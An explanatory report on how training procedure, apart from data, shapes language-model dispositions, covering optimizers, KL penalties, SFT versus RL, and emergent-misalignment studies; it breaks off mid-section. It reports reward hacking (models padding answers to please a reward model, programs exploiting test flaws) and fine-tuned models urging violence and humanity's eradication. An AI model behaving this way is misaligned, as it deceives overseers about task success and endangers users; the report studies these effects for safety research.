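# How training procedure, apart from training data, changes model dispositions

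## What counts as a change of procedure with the data held fixed

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, developers collect examples, run the network on them, and adjust the weights in small steps until the outputs fit. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It writes by drawing one token at a time from those probabilities.

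The training procedure is everything about training except the examples. It includes how far the weights move at each step, when training stops, and whether the model imitates given answers or earns a reward for its own. Explanations of a model's behavior usually begin with the examples, as when a model is rude because it was trained on rude text. This report is about how much the procedure alone changes a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do across many situations, including ones unlike its training. An example is refusing to help with a burglary however someone words the request, as opposed to getting one memorized question right.

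### Loss, gradient and optimizer

The loss measures how badly a network's outputs fit the examples. For a language model, it is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next token. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. The gradient lists, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

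For example, suppose a network computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 2. The loss is the squared error, (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². With both weights at zero, the loss is 4 and the gradient is (−4, −4). The simplest optimizer, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), multiplies the gradient by a small number, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the weights. A learning rate of 0.1 takes the weights to (0.4, 0.4) and the loss down to 1.44. Further steps move the weights toward (1, 1), where the loss is zero. In a real network, SGD computes each gradient on a small random batch of examples, which is why it is called "stochastic".

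Other optimizers change the gradient before applying it. Suppose the gradient for one weight is steadily 4 and for another 0.04. SGD moves the first weight a hundred times as far as the second. Adam, long the standard choice for language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running measure of its recent size, so the two weights move about equally far. Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales the update for a whole matrix of weights at once so that a few directions cannot dominate it.

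Regularization is any pressure in training other than the pressure to fit the data. Weight decay, a common kind, shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay setting of 0.01, a weight of 2 drops to 1.998 unless the gradient pushes it back. Developers can also restrict which numbers training can change. LoRA, a way of adapting a finished model with fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a LoRA of rank 16 trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

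### Why the examples do not settle the outcome

Any pair of weights that sums to 2 fits the toy network's one example perfectly. SGD moves both weights by the same amount at every step, so training that starts from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and training that starts from (1, −1) ends at (2, 0). On the input (1, 0), the first network outputs 1 and the second outputs 2. More data of the same kind would not separate them, because both networks are right on every example where x₁ equals x₂ and the answer is their sum, including any held back for testing. The two networks differ because of their starting points, since they were trained on the same data.

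Large networks can also fit the same training data in a great many ways. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified when it can produce many different networks that perform equally well on new data from the same distribution as the training data. They took production-grade pipelines for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and retrained the networks while varying arbitrary choices such as the random seed (the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples). They then ran stress tests on subgroups of patients or users, corrupted or shifted inputs, and pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. In every application, networks that scored alike on ordinary held-out data performed differently on the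 stress tests.

A skin-cancer classifier may rely on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. That flaw comes from the photographs, so every network trained on them should share it. When identically trained networks fail in different ways, the data cannot be the whole explanation.

Varying the seed shows that the training data don't fully determine a network's behavior, but not that a deliberate change, such as switching from SGD to Adam, shifts behavior in the same direction every time. A developer would need that consistency to shape behavior through the training procedure.

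### Imitation, reward and preference

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on something narrower. Most of the evidence about dispositions comes from fine-tuning, which takes several forms.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) the model learns to reproduce given responses. In reinforcement learning (RL) it produces responses itself, and training makes each one more or less likely according to a reward. Take the prompt "What is 17 times 24?" For SFT the dataset contains the response "408", and training raises its probability. For RL the model writes several answers, a checker gives 1 to each "408" and 0 to the rest, and training favors whatever earned the 1. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set the two objectives side by side. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the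 model answers prompt x with response y:

- SFT minimizes the average of −log π(y|x), with prompts and responses both drawn from the dataset.
- RL maximizes the average of the reward r(x, y), with prompts drawn from the dataset and responses drawn from the model.

SFT and RL are closely related. Jiang and colleagues show that the SFT gradient is what RL would produce under an odd reward, which is 1/π(y|x) for reproducing the dataset's response exactly and zero for any other response. If the model gave that response a probability of 1%, the reward is 100. SFT therefore pushes the model hardest toward the responses it was least likely to write by itself.

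Training is on-policy when the samples come from the current model ("policy" is the RL word for the model being trained) and off-policy when they come from anywhere else, such as human writers, another model or an earlier version of the same one. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people who work on preference tuning often also use "on-policy" for responses from the checkpoint where the tuning began, which the strict definition excludes.

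RL needs some restraint, because a model can drift a long way in pursuit of reward. The usual measure of drift is the KL divergence, which says how far one probability distribution lies from another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

KL divergence depends on direction. Let P be a fair coin and Q a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. Then KL(P‖Q) is 0.51 and KL(Q‖P) is 0.37. In the form Lambert gives as standard, developers subtract β·KL(π‖π_ref) from the reward, where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. In this direction, the penalty is large when the model gives high probability to text that the starting model would almost never have produced.

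Preference optimization trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better: two summaries of an article, for instance, with a rater's choice between them. Three algorithms come up repeatedly in the literature. With PPO, developers first fit a reward model to the pairs and then run RL against it, limiting how much the model gains from any single update. DPO skips the reward model. Its loss, for a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, is

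−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] )

where σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred response gains on the rejected one, relative to the starting model. SimPO drops the starting model from the formula as well, and compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, asking for a set margin between them.

Forgetting is a side effect in which a model loses earlier abilities or behavior when trained on something new. For example, a model fine-tuned on medical questions may get worse at arithmetic. Reward hacking is another side effect, in which a model earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. Lambert describes models that learned to write long, confident-sounding answers because the reward model scored them highly, even though they were no more helpful.

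### Four kinds of change

Changes of procedure differ in how far they leave the data alone.

| What changes | Examples | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|
| The update rule and its settings | SGD or Adam; learning rate; stopping time; LoRA or all weights | The same tokens, though perhaps more or fewer passes over them |
| Added penalties | Weight decay; a KL penalty | The same tokens in SFT; in RL, a penalty also alters the responses the model goes on to write |
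| The form of the signal | Imitation, preference pairs or reward | The same prompts or task, with different information about each |
| Who generates the samples | Human writers, another model or the model itself | The same prompts, with different responses |

Only the first row, and the second row within SFT, literally hold the data fixed. DPO uses rejected responses, which SFT does not include, and RL uses text generated during training. In the lower two rows, "comparable data" means the same prompts or the same task, but not always the same tokens, so one could describe the same result as an effect of procedure or of data.

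A safety experiment shows that this ambiguity arises in practice. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small Llama model on two ordinary question-and-answer collections and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests it then fulfilled. Fine-tuning on the harmless human-written answers made the model much less safe. When they replaced those answers with ones the model had written before fine-tuning, and trained again with the same questions and settings, most of the damage disappeared. Fraser and colleagues conclude that the content or format of the data is the main cause, since the fine-tuning method was identical in both cases. A researcher interested in on-policy training could cite the same results as evidence that who generates the samples matters a great deal. Both readings are correct, and they differ only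 in whether they count the change of answers as a change of data or of procedure.

Datasets that look matched can still differ in unintended ways. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The safe advice appeared to repair the model within 40 examples, and the second round of risky advice had no effect. But the safe answers were considerably longer than the risky ones. When the answers were of similar length, most of the rapid repair disappeared and the second round of risky advice affected the model.

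### What a fair comparison needs

Both procedures have to start from the same model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, an OpenAI study, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without safety training to give bad advice. Under SFT, both kinds became misaligned to a similar degree. Under RL, the models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. The researchers guess that the starting model matters more when it generates the training samples, as it does in RL. If that is right, a comparison of SFT and RL can come out differently depending on the starting model.

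The runs also need to reach the same level of success on the training task. A run that has learned less has usually changed less, so it will look safer, or seem to have forgotten less, simply because its training is unfinished. The same OpenAI study did not match its runs this way. Its SFT runs used GPT-4o and its RL runs used o3-mini, and for RL the researchers chose the latest checkpoint that was still mostly coherent. This design can show that bad advice spreads under both methods, but not under which method it spreads further.

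Each method needs settings tuned for it, so using a single shared recipe often makes a comparison unfair. Lambert advises trying about ten learning rates over a wide range for a new base model and then searching again within the best region. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on thirteen harmful datasets with one fixed LoRA configuration, and one model, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed. They suspect this was because of its architecture, since LoRA reached the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. It is therefore unclear whether the model is robust or the recipe had too little effect on it.

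Several random seeds are also necessary. In the most extreme case, models that Fraser and colleagues trained identically except for the seed fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the unsafe requests. Lambert recommends running several seeds on the best settings to get the strongest model, which is sensible for a product, but a comparison needs the typical run and the spread around it.

Finally, the test must use inputs outside the training distribution. In the toy network, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) give the same output whenever x₁ equals x₂, so tests on such inputs can't distinguish them.

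### Emergent misalignment as a test bed

Many later studies of dispositions reuse a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with a response that contained a security hole. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. As Domingues and colleagues recount, it suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and argued for the eradication of humanity. This is an example of emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful or deceptive behavior after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Matched training on harmless code did not produce it.

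The core finding has held up. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with three seeds per dataset and a stricter grader, and got the same effect by training on bad advice in eight other fields, including law and car maintenance. Training on correct answers to the same questions did not produce the effect, but RL that rewarded wrong answers did. This set-up is convenient for studying procedure because the training data are small and cheap to produce, the behavior of interest lies far outside them, and a researcher can change the training algorithm while keeping the bad examples fixed.

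The scoring is the weak part. In the usual version, researchers ask the model eight open-ended questions and sample perhaps 50 answers to each. A second language model, the judge, then gives each answer two scores from 0 to 100, one for alignment with human values and one for coherence. Researchers exclude refusals, stray computer code and answers with a coherence score of 50 or less. The misalignment rate is the share of the remaining answers with an alignment score below 30. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) explains that a judge tends to give gibberish a low alignment score, so without the coherence cutoff the rate would rise whenever a model became less fluent.

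Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored identical answers under different judging rules and found that the measured rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the rule. For one model, trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 26.87% if a score of exactly 30 counted as aligned and 42.00% if it counted as misaligned. The gap was large because judges tend to give round-number scores, and many answers scored exactly 30. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each, instead of taking the most likely score, gave 32.71% under either rule. For another model, the rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9% depending on the judge and the boundary. The standard prompt may also skew the scores, since it tells the judge "I am worried it might be harmful for humans" before asking for a score.

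Small misalignment rates are especially hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 5,000 harmless statements of unpopular taste in art and music, and 5.88% of its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Other researchers had reported 4.01% after training on deliberately bad code. A difference of two or three percentage points between optimizers on this measure would mean very little without a control model trained on harmless data.

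A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehavior have changed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user. The usual eight-question rate tracked the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But two models with identical rates typically differed by 0.28 on the behavior where they were furthest apart, on a scale where 1 is the worst possible shift. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a rate of 0.00 on the standard questions but raised discrimination by 0.18. Ministral-3-14B, the model with the largest shift toward misalignment, also lost almost seven points on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, so some of its bad answers may have been merely incompetent.

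Model judges are still useful. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) checked a stronger judge, Claude Opus 4.8, against people who did not know which condition each answer came from. Agreement was high (a kappa of 0.871, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), with very few false alarms, although the judge missed about 15% of the answers that people marked as misaligned. Comparisons are also more reliable than absolute rates. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) moved the alignment threshold between 20 and 40 across 75 training runs, and the direction of change stayed the same in more than 96% of them. This is only partial support, because the check did not vary the judge or the questions. Still, it is a reason to prefer studies that train the same model in two ways and score both with one judge over comparisons of rates from separate papers.

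## Mathematical results on which solution a procedure selects

When many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well, the training procedure determines which one a network ends up with. For a few simple models, mathematicians can work out exactly which one. The simplest case has two weights and one training example.

### One example, two optimizers

Suppose a linear model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with both weights starting at zero, and is trained on a single input, (2, 1), whose correct answer is 5. The loss is (2w₁ + w₂ − 5)², which is zero for every pair of weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 5.

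The gradient of this loss is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent moves the first weight twice as far as the second at every step and stops at (2, 1). Sign descent uses only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so it moves every weight by the same amount. With steps that shrink over time, it stops at (5/3, 5/3). Sign descent is often used as a simplified model of Adam, which also moves every weight by roughly the same amount.

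The two models have the same form and were trained on the same data, with the same loss and starting point. Both are exactly right on the training example, but on the new input (0, 3), the first predicts 3 and the second predicts 5.

An L2 penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the weights. With a penalty strength of 5, the quantity to minimize is (2w₁ + w₂ − 5)² + 5(w₁² + w₂²), and the minimum is at (1, 0.5).

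| Procedure | Final weights | Prediction on (2, 1) | Prediction on (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2, 1) | 5 | 3 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 5 | 5 |
| Either, with the L2 penalty | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The penalty makes the model less accurate, since it now predicts 2.5 where the answer is 5. The choice of optimizer also stops mattering, because the penalized loss has only one minimum and both methods find it. A weaker penalty reduces accuracy less, and at a strength of 0.05 the minimum is at about (1.98, 0.99). As the strength falls toward zero, the minimum approaches (2, 1), which is where gradient descent ends without a penalty. Gradient descent thus behaves as if the loss included a vanishingly small L2 penalty. Researchers call this an implicit bias, meaning a tendency toward certain solutions that comes from the optimizer and not from any term in the loss.

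### Minimum norms and maximum margins

The example illustrates a general pattern in which different optimizers favor solutions that are small under different norms, which are measures of the size of a set of weights. In linear regression starting from zero weights, gradient descent reaches the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean norm, the ordinary length of the weight vector. In the example, that length is 2.24 for gradient descent's solution, (2, 1), and 2.36 for sign descent's solution, (5/3, 5/3). Sign descent reaches a fit with a small max-norm, the size of the largest single weight, which is 1.67 for its solution and 2 for gradient descent's.

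*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (Qu, Huang and Horvath, 2026) proves which solutions sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, and Muon reach when a weight matrix W is trained to map one input x to a target vector y. Sign descent converges to y·sign(x)ᵀ/‖x‖₁, where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the input's entries. No exact fit has a smaller max-norm, which is the largest absolute value of any entry in the matrix. Muon converges to y·xᵀ/‖x‖₂², where ‖x‖₂ is the input's length. No exact fit has a smaller spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. Both proofs leave out momentum, start from zero and require step sizes that shrink toward zero while their sum grows without limit. Plain gradient descent converges to the same solution as Muon, so these theorems distinguish Muon from Adam but not from SGD.

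As with the earlier toy network, the starting point affects the result. Gradient descent on a linear regression reaches the exact fit nearest to where it began. For fine-tuning, it therefore matters which solutions are near the original model and how distance is measured.

Classification under the logistic loss works differently because there is no exact fit to reach. A classifier that already gets every training example right can always lower its loss by scaling up all its weights, so the weights grow forever and only their direction settles. That direction depends on the margin, which is the score by which the classifier gets its hardest training example right, relative to the size of its weights. *An Unconstrained Layer-Peeled Perspective on Neural Collapse* (2021) recounts that gradient descent under this loss converges to a solution with a large margin. The norm that measures the size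 of the weights again depends on the optimizer. Qu and colleagues cite proofs that Adam maximizes the margin under the max-norm and Muon maximizes it under the spectral norm.

Suppose the training set is the single point (2, 1), labeled positive. Gradient descent converges to the direction (2, 1), and sign descent converges to (1, 1). The new input (−2, 3) gets a score of −1 from the first and +1 from the second, so the two classifiers put it in opposite classes even though both label the training point correctly.

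*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier work that treats each optimizer as gradient descent under its own norm, or measure of distance. Among all steps of a given size, the one that lowers the loss most depends on how size is measured. If size means Euclidean length, the best step follows the gradient. If it means the largest change to any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the full amount allowed, which is sign descent.

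These theorems cover a small part of what people train. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) notes that most analyses are limited to one kind of network at a time and that many assume training converges. A deep network's loss surface also has many separate valleys, so optimizers can differ in which valley they enter as well as where in it they stop. Pascanu and colleagues therefore expect the choice of optimizer to matter more in deep networks than in simple models. This expectation is reasonable, but nobody has a formula like the ones above for a transformer.

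### Why reinforcement learning may stay near its starting point

Distance between weights is hard to interpret because two networks with very different weights can behave identically, and a small change in weights can alter behavior a great deal. A result about RL instead uses the distance between the models' output probabilities.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, consider a model choosing from a finite set of answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Any way of dividing the probability among the correct answers earns full reward, so there are many optimal policies. The authors first look at rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from the model and throwing away the wrong ones. Their Lemma 5.1 describes what is left. If p is the model's distribution and R the reward, rejection sampling gives the distribution q that

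minimizes KL(q‖p) subject to the average of R under q being 1.

In other words, it gives the always-correct distribution closest to the original model. The proof is short. Let S be the set of correct answers, p(S) their total probability under the model, and p(·|S) the model's distribution after rejection sampling. For any q that gives only correct answers,

KL(q‖p) = KL(q‖p(·|S)) − log p(S).

The last term is the same for every such q, and the first is zero only when q equals p(·|S).

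Suppose a model gives one correct answer with probability 0.4, another correct answer with probability 0.1, and a wrong answer with probability 0.5. Rejection sampling raises the probabilities of the correct answers to 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a KL divergence of 0.69 from the original model. A model fine-tuned to imitate only the rarer correct answer is also always right, but its KL divergence from the original is 2.30.

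*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that explains the gap. It splits the divergence into one part for how often the model is right and another for the mix of answers within the right group and within the wrong group. Going from 50% to 100% correct adds 0.69 in both cases. The reweighted model's divergence stays at 0.69 because it keeps the four-to-one mix of correct answers, while the imitator's rises by another 1.61 because it no longer gives the more common correct answer.

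SFT would also end at 0.8 and 0.2 if its dataset contained the two correct answers in a ratio of four to one. Its result depends on the mix of correct answers in the dataset, whereas in RL the mix comes from the model's own outputs.

Theorem 5.2 extends the lemma from filtering to training. Policy gradient, the basic RL method, raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. Under suitable conditions, Shenfeld and colleagues prove that it converges to

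π† = the policy that minimizes KL(π‖π₀) among all π in P* ∩ Π,

where π₀ is the starting model, P* is the set of always-correct policies and Π is the set of policies the model can represent. The objective contains no KL penalty. The proof treats training as two alternating moves. The first reweights the current policy toward its correct answers, as in the lemma, and the second fits the model to the reweighted distribution. Repeating these moves leads to the nearest optimal policy.

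### Where the theorem's assumptions fail

The theorem assumes a finite set of answers and a convex family of policies. In the detailed version, the family is exponential, meaning that log-probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. This version also assumes that every policy in the family gives every answer some probability, and that some policy in the family is always correct. Read literally, these last two assumptions conflict, since a policy that gives wrong answers some probability is sometimes wrong. The optimum can then only be a limit that training approaches.

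The convergence condition is more important, and it requires the fitting move to be exact each time or its errors to add up to a finite total. Ordinary policy gradient takes one small step instead. In the three-answer example, suppose the model has one adjustable score per answer, which a softmax converts to probabilities. A small gradient step raises the score of each correct answer in proportion to that answer's current probability, so the common answer gains faster than the rare one. When the model reaches 90% accuracy, the ratio between them has grown from 4 to 1 to roughly 10 to 1. With unlimited training, the rarer answer disappears and the KL ends at 0.92. This is much closer to the starting model than the imitator's 2.30, which fits the theorem's broad message, but it is above the minimum of 0.69, so the theorem's exact conclusion does not hold here.

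Training may also fail to converge on a correct policy. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) studies a similar softmax policy with three outcomes: success, a fallback answer and an error. If success starts out unlikely, plain policy gradient can get trapped near a policy that almost always falls back or almost always errs. This happens because the update toward success is proportional to its current probability, so training barely increases that probability when it is close to zero.

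Language models depart from the assumptions in other ways. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent do not generally form an exponential family, so training may not converge exactly to the nearest policy. The set of possible answers is finite if their length is limited, but it is too large for training to sample more than a tiny fraction. Many rewards also score answers on a scale rather than as right or wrong.

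The theorem also describes a single distribution over answers. A language model has a different distribution for every prompt, and all of them depend on the same weights. Training on arithmetic can therefore change answers about medicine, and reaching the minimum KL on the arithmetic prompts does not limit that change.

Shenfeld and colleagues offer the theorem as an explanation of why RL caused less forgetting than SFT in their experiments. That explanation also has a gap, because the theorem is about minimizing KL(π‖π₀), while the reverse, KL(π₀‖π), best predicted forgetting in the experiments. In the three-answer example, KL(π₀‖π) is infinite for both the reweighted model and the imitator, because both give zero probability to a wrong answer that the starting model gave half the time. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, since the two directions tracked forgetting almost equally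 well in practice.

### Forward and reverse KL

An explicit KL penalty in RL works much as the L2 penalty did in the regression example. With a penalty of strength β, the single best policy π* is the starting policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), where r is the reward, and then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1. For β = 0.5, the three answers get probabilities of 0.70, 0.18 and 0.12. The correct answers keep their four-to-one ratio whichever optimizer is used, but the model is now wrong 12% of the time. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* proves that a KL penalty on the whole policy always leaves some shortfall of this kind, for both forward and reverse KL.

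In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) use this best policy to compare RL with SFT. Maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing KL(π‖π*), which they call the reverse KL. If the SFT examples come from π*, SFT minimizes the forward KL, KL(π*‖π).

The difference matters when a model cannot match its target exactly. Suppose the target gives two answers equally often and a model always gives the first. The reverse KL is 0.69, but the forward KL is infinite because the model gives no probability to an answer that the target gives half the time. Forward KL therefore pushes a model to cover all of the target's answers, while reverse KL lets it cover only some of them. Chen and colleagues found that RL preserved old abilities better than SFT when they fine-tuned language models, which is the opposite of what this reasoning would predict.

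A toy model meant to resolve the conflict uses two bell curves on a number line, one for what the model already does and one for a new task. Learning is the increase in overlap with the new curve, and forgetting is the decrease in overlap with the old one, both measured from 0 to 1. The SFT version trains on samples from the new curve, and the RL version trains on samples from the model itself.

If the model is a single bell curve, it has to move away from the old task to reach the new one. At a gain of 0.9 on the new task, training with the SFT objective loses 0.64 of the old overlap and training with the RL objective loses 0.70, as usually predicted. The order reverses if the model is a mixture of two bell curves, one of which already sits on the old task. To reach the same gain, SFT training first stretches the free curve and then takes probability from the old one, losing 0.12 of the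 old overlap. RL training moves the free curve to the new task and leaves the old one largely intact.

Chen and colleagues argue that real language models resemble the mixture, since they can do many different things. This is plausible, but the toy model has no prompts, so its old and new tasks share a single probability distribution, and raising the probability of one lowers that of the other. In a language model, the probabilities for each prompt sum to 1 separately, so improving an answer to a chemistry question doesn't directly lower the probability of an answer about history. Interference comes through the shared weights, which the toy model leaves out. The toy model does show that the usual argument about forward and reverse KL depends on the shape of the starting model, but experiments are needed to determine whether RL forgets less in practice.

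### The case for architecture over the optimizer

A rival theory, the volume hypothesis, attributes little of a network's generalization to the optimizer. If nearly all the weight settings that fit the training data generalize well, almost any method of finding a fit will find one that does. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) states the hypothesis as the idea that, apart from the loss, the relative volumes of regions of weight space are the main influence on which networks gradient descent produces.

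Nothing like this holds for the two-weight model. If one of its exact fits is chosen at random, with each weight between −10 and 10, the prediction on (0, 3) can be anything from −30 to 30. Deep networks differ because they are so redundant. A simple function needs only a few of a large network's weights, and the rest can vary without changing the output much, whereas a complicated function needs precise values for most of the weights. Simple functions therefore take up far more of the weight space.

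Madhow and Wang (2026) formalize this intuition in *Deep lifts*. They prove an error bound for a learning rule that picks weights uniformly at random from all those that fit the data. Suppose a small network of width w and depth d can explain the data, and the network being trained has width W and depth D. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is then at most about wdWD/n, where n is the number of examples. If the trained network has width 1,000 and depth 10, and a network of width 10 and depth 3 can explain the data, wdWD is 300,000, while the trained network has about nine million weights. Good generalization is therefore possible without help from an optimizer if a simple explanation of the data exists.

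Real optimizers could still behave differently from random choice. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by training a network a million times with SGD to tell odd from even handwritten digits. They used 10,000 training images and recorded how each trained network labeled 100 test images. About 10³⁰ labelings of those test images are possible, all compatible with a perfect training score. They estimated how often randomly sampled weights would produce each labeling, using a standard approximation for very wide networks.

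The two sets of probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The labelings that appeared under both methods accounted for 97.70% of SGD's results and 99.96% of those from random sampling. The average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for random sampling. Adam and several other optimizers also agreed closely with random sampling, though they differed slightly but measurably from one another. Mingard and colleagues conclude that architecture is the main cause of good generalization and that the optimizer has smaller effects.

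Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, trained models without gradients. One of their methods guesses random weights until a guess gets every training example right. They report that this method matches the test accuracy of SGD on small training sets, where such guessing is feasible.

### Replies to the volume argument

Later work has cast doubt on that last result. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes an experiment by Peleg and Hein in which guessing generalized worse than SGD. Peleg and Hein attributed the earlier match between the two to how Chiang and colleagues had initialized the networks and normalized the loss. But another group, using larger training sets and a method from physics, had found support for the volume hypothesis.

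Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. Using small image classifiers whose weights could only be +1 or −1, they estimated the typical test accuracy of randomly chosen networks that fit the training set perfectly. With 30 handwritten digits as training data, their base network reached 28.5% under random choice and 58.7% under gradient descent. With 600 digits, the figures were 75.0% and 88.5%, so the gap fell from about 30 percentage points to 13.5. It also shrank in most other comparisons, though not at every step. The training sets were tiny by modern standards and such weights are unusual, so it is unclear how small the gap becomes in a large network. Still, the trend favors the volume hypothesis where data are plentiful, as they are in pretraining but often not in fine-tuning.

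Another reply is that training may not preserve the architecture's preferences. Random networks favor simple functions, but Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* that this describes networks before training. They varied the scale of an image classifier's random starting weights and tested whether it still affected the network after training. Under SGD with a low learning rate, test accuracy ranged from 58.6% to 85.0%, although every network fit at least 99.5% of its training data. Adam and Muon reduced the spread to about four percentage points. A well-tuned SGD recipe, with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and altered copies of the images, eliminated it.

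The optimizer and its settings can clearly determine how much of the starting point survives training. But the large difference appeared with SGD settings chosen as a diagnostic, and it disappeared under a practical training recipe. Das and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the whole recipe, not on the optimizer alone.

The volume theory is also compatible with extra effects from optimizers. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) argues that volume explains much of generalization but acknowledges that gradient descent has further biases. The disagreement is mostly about why networks generalize at all, so a researcher can attribute generalization to architecture and still find that Adam and SGD lead to different dispositions.

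### What follows for dispositions

Almost all the evidence for the volume hypothesis comes from testing networks on new inputs of the same kind as their training data. In the experiment on odd and even digits, two networks counted as the same function if they agreed on 100 ordinary test images, even though they might have disagreed completely on letters or upside-down digits. Such agreement is therefore weak evidence about dispositions. Most of these studies also train networks from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from one particular model. The average behavior of all networks that fit the fine-tuning data is a poor guide to where a short run from that model will end.

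The theorems on implicit bias are relevant to unfamiliar inputs, but they don't link norms to behavior. Suppose the second feature of the input is recorded in units ten times smaller, so that the training input (2, 1) becomes (2, 10) and the new input (0, 3) becomes (0, 30). Gradient descent now predicts 14.4 on the new input and sign descent predicts 12.5, whereas before the change of units they predicted 3 and 5. Each method still finds the smallest weights by its own measure, but both predictions have changed and gradient descent now gives the larger one. Knowing that Adam favors a small max-norm is therefore not enough to predict whether it will make a model more honest or more inclined to flatter.

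The result on policy gradient is more relevant to dispositions, because it is about the probabilities of actual answers. Suppose that both "correct" answers in the three-answer example are programs that pass an automatic test. The common one exploits a flaw in the test, and the rare one solves the problem. A procedure that stays as close as possible to the starting model will exploit the flaw 80% of the time. Ordinary policy gradient will exploit it even more often, because it favors the more common answer. SFT on honest solutions would move the model further, to a KL of 2.30, but give a better result. Staying close to the starting model preserves its bad habits as well as its good ones, so a small KL is a safety advantage only if the starting model was safe.

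None of these results gives the size of an effect in a large language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, describes a similar limit in theorems about very wide networks whose weights hardly move during training. Those theorems may explain why training converges, but not how a network learns useful features. The theorems in this section are most useful for suggesting predictions to test, for example that Adam and SGD should lead to different behavior on unfamiliar inputs even when their training losses match.

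## Experiments that change only the optimizer

The direct way to test that prediction is to train a network twice, with the same starting weights and data but different optimizers. The results are easier to follow if you know what each optimizer does to a gradient.

### One gradient, three updates

Most of a network's weights are in matrices, each of which turns a list of inputs into a list of outputs. Suppose a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, and its gradient on the first training step has the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

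SGD's update is proportional to this gradient. The gradient matrix maps the input (1, 1) to (9, 9) and (1, −1) to (1, −1), so SGD changes the layer's response to (1, 1) nine times as much as its response to (1, −1).

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. On the first step this gives 1 or −1 for every weight, so all weights move by the same amount. Later steps depend on how steady the gradient is. If a weight's gradient is 3 at every step, Adam keeps moving it by the full learning rate. If the gradient alternates between 3 and −3, its average is close to zero while the average square stays at 9, so the weight barely moves.

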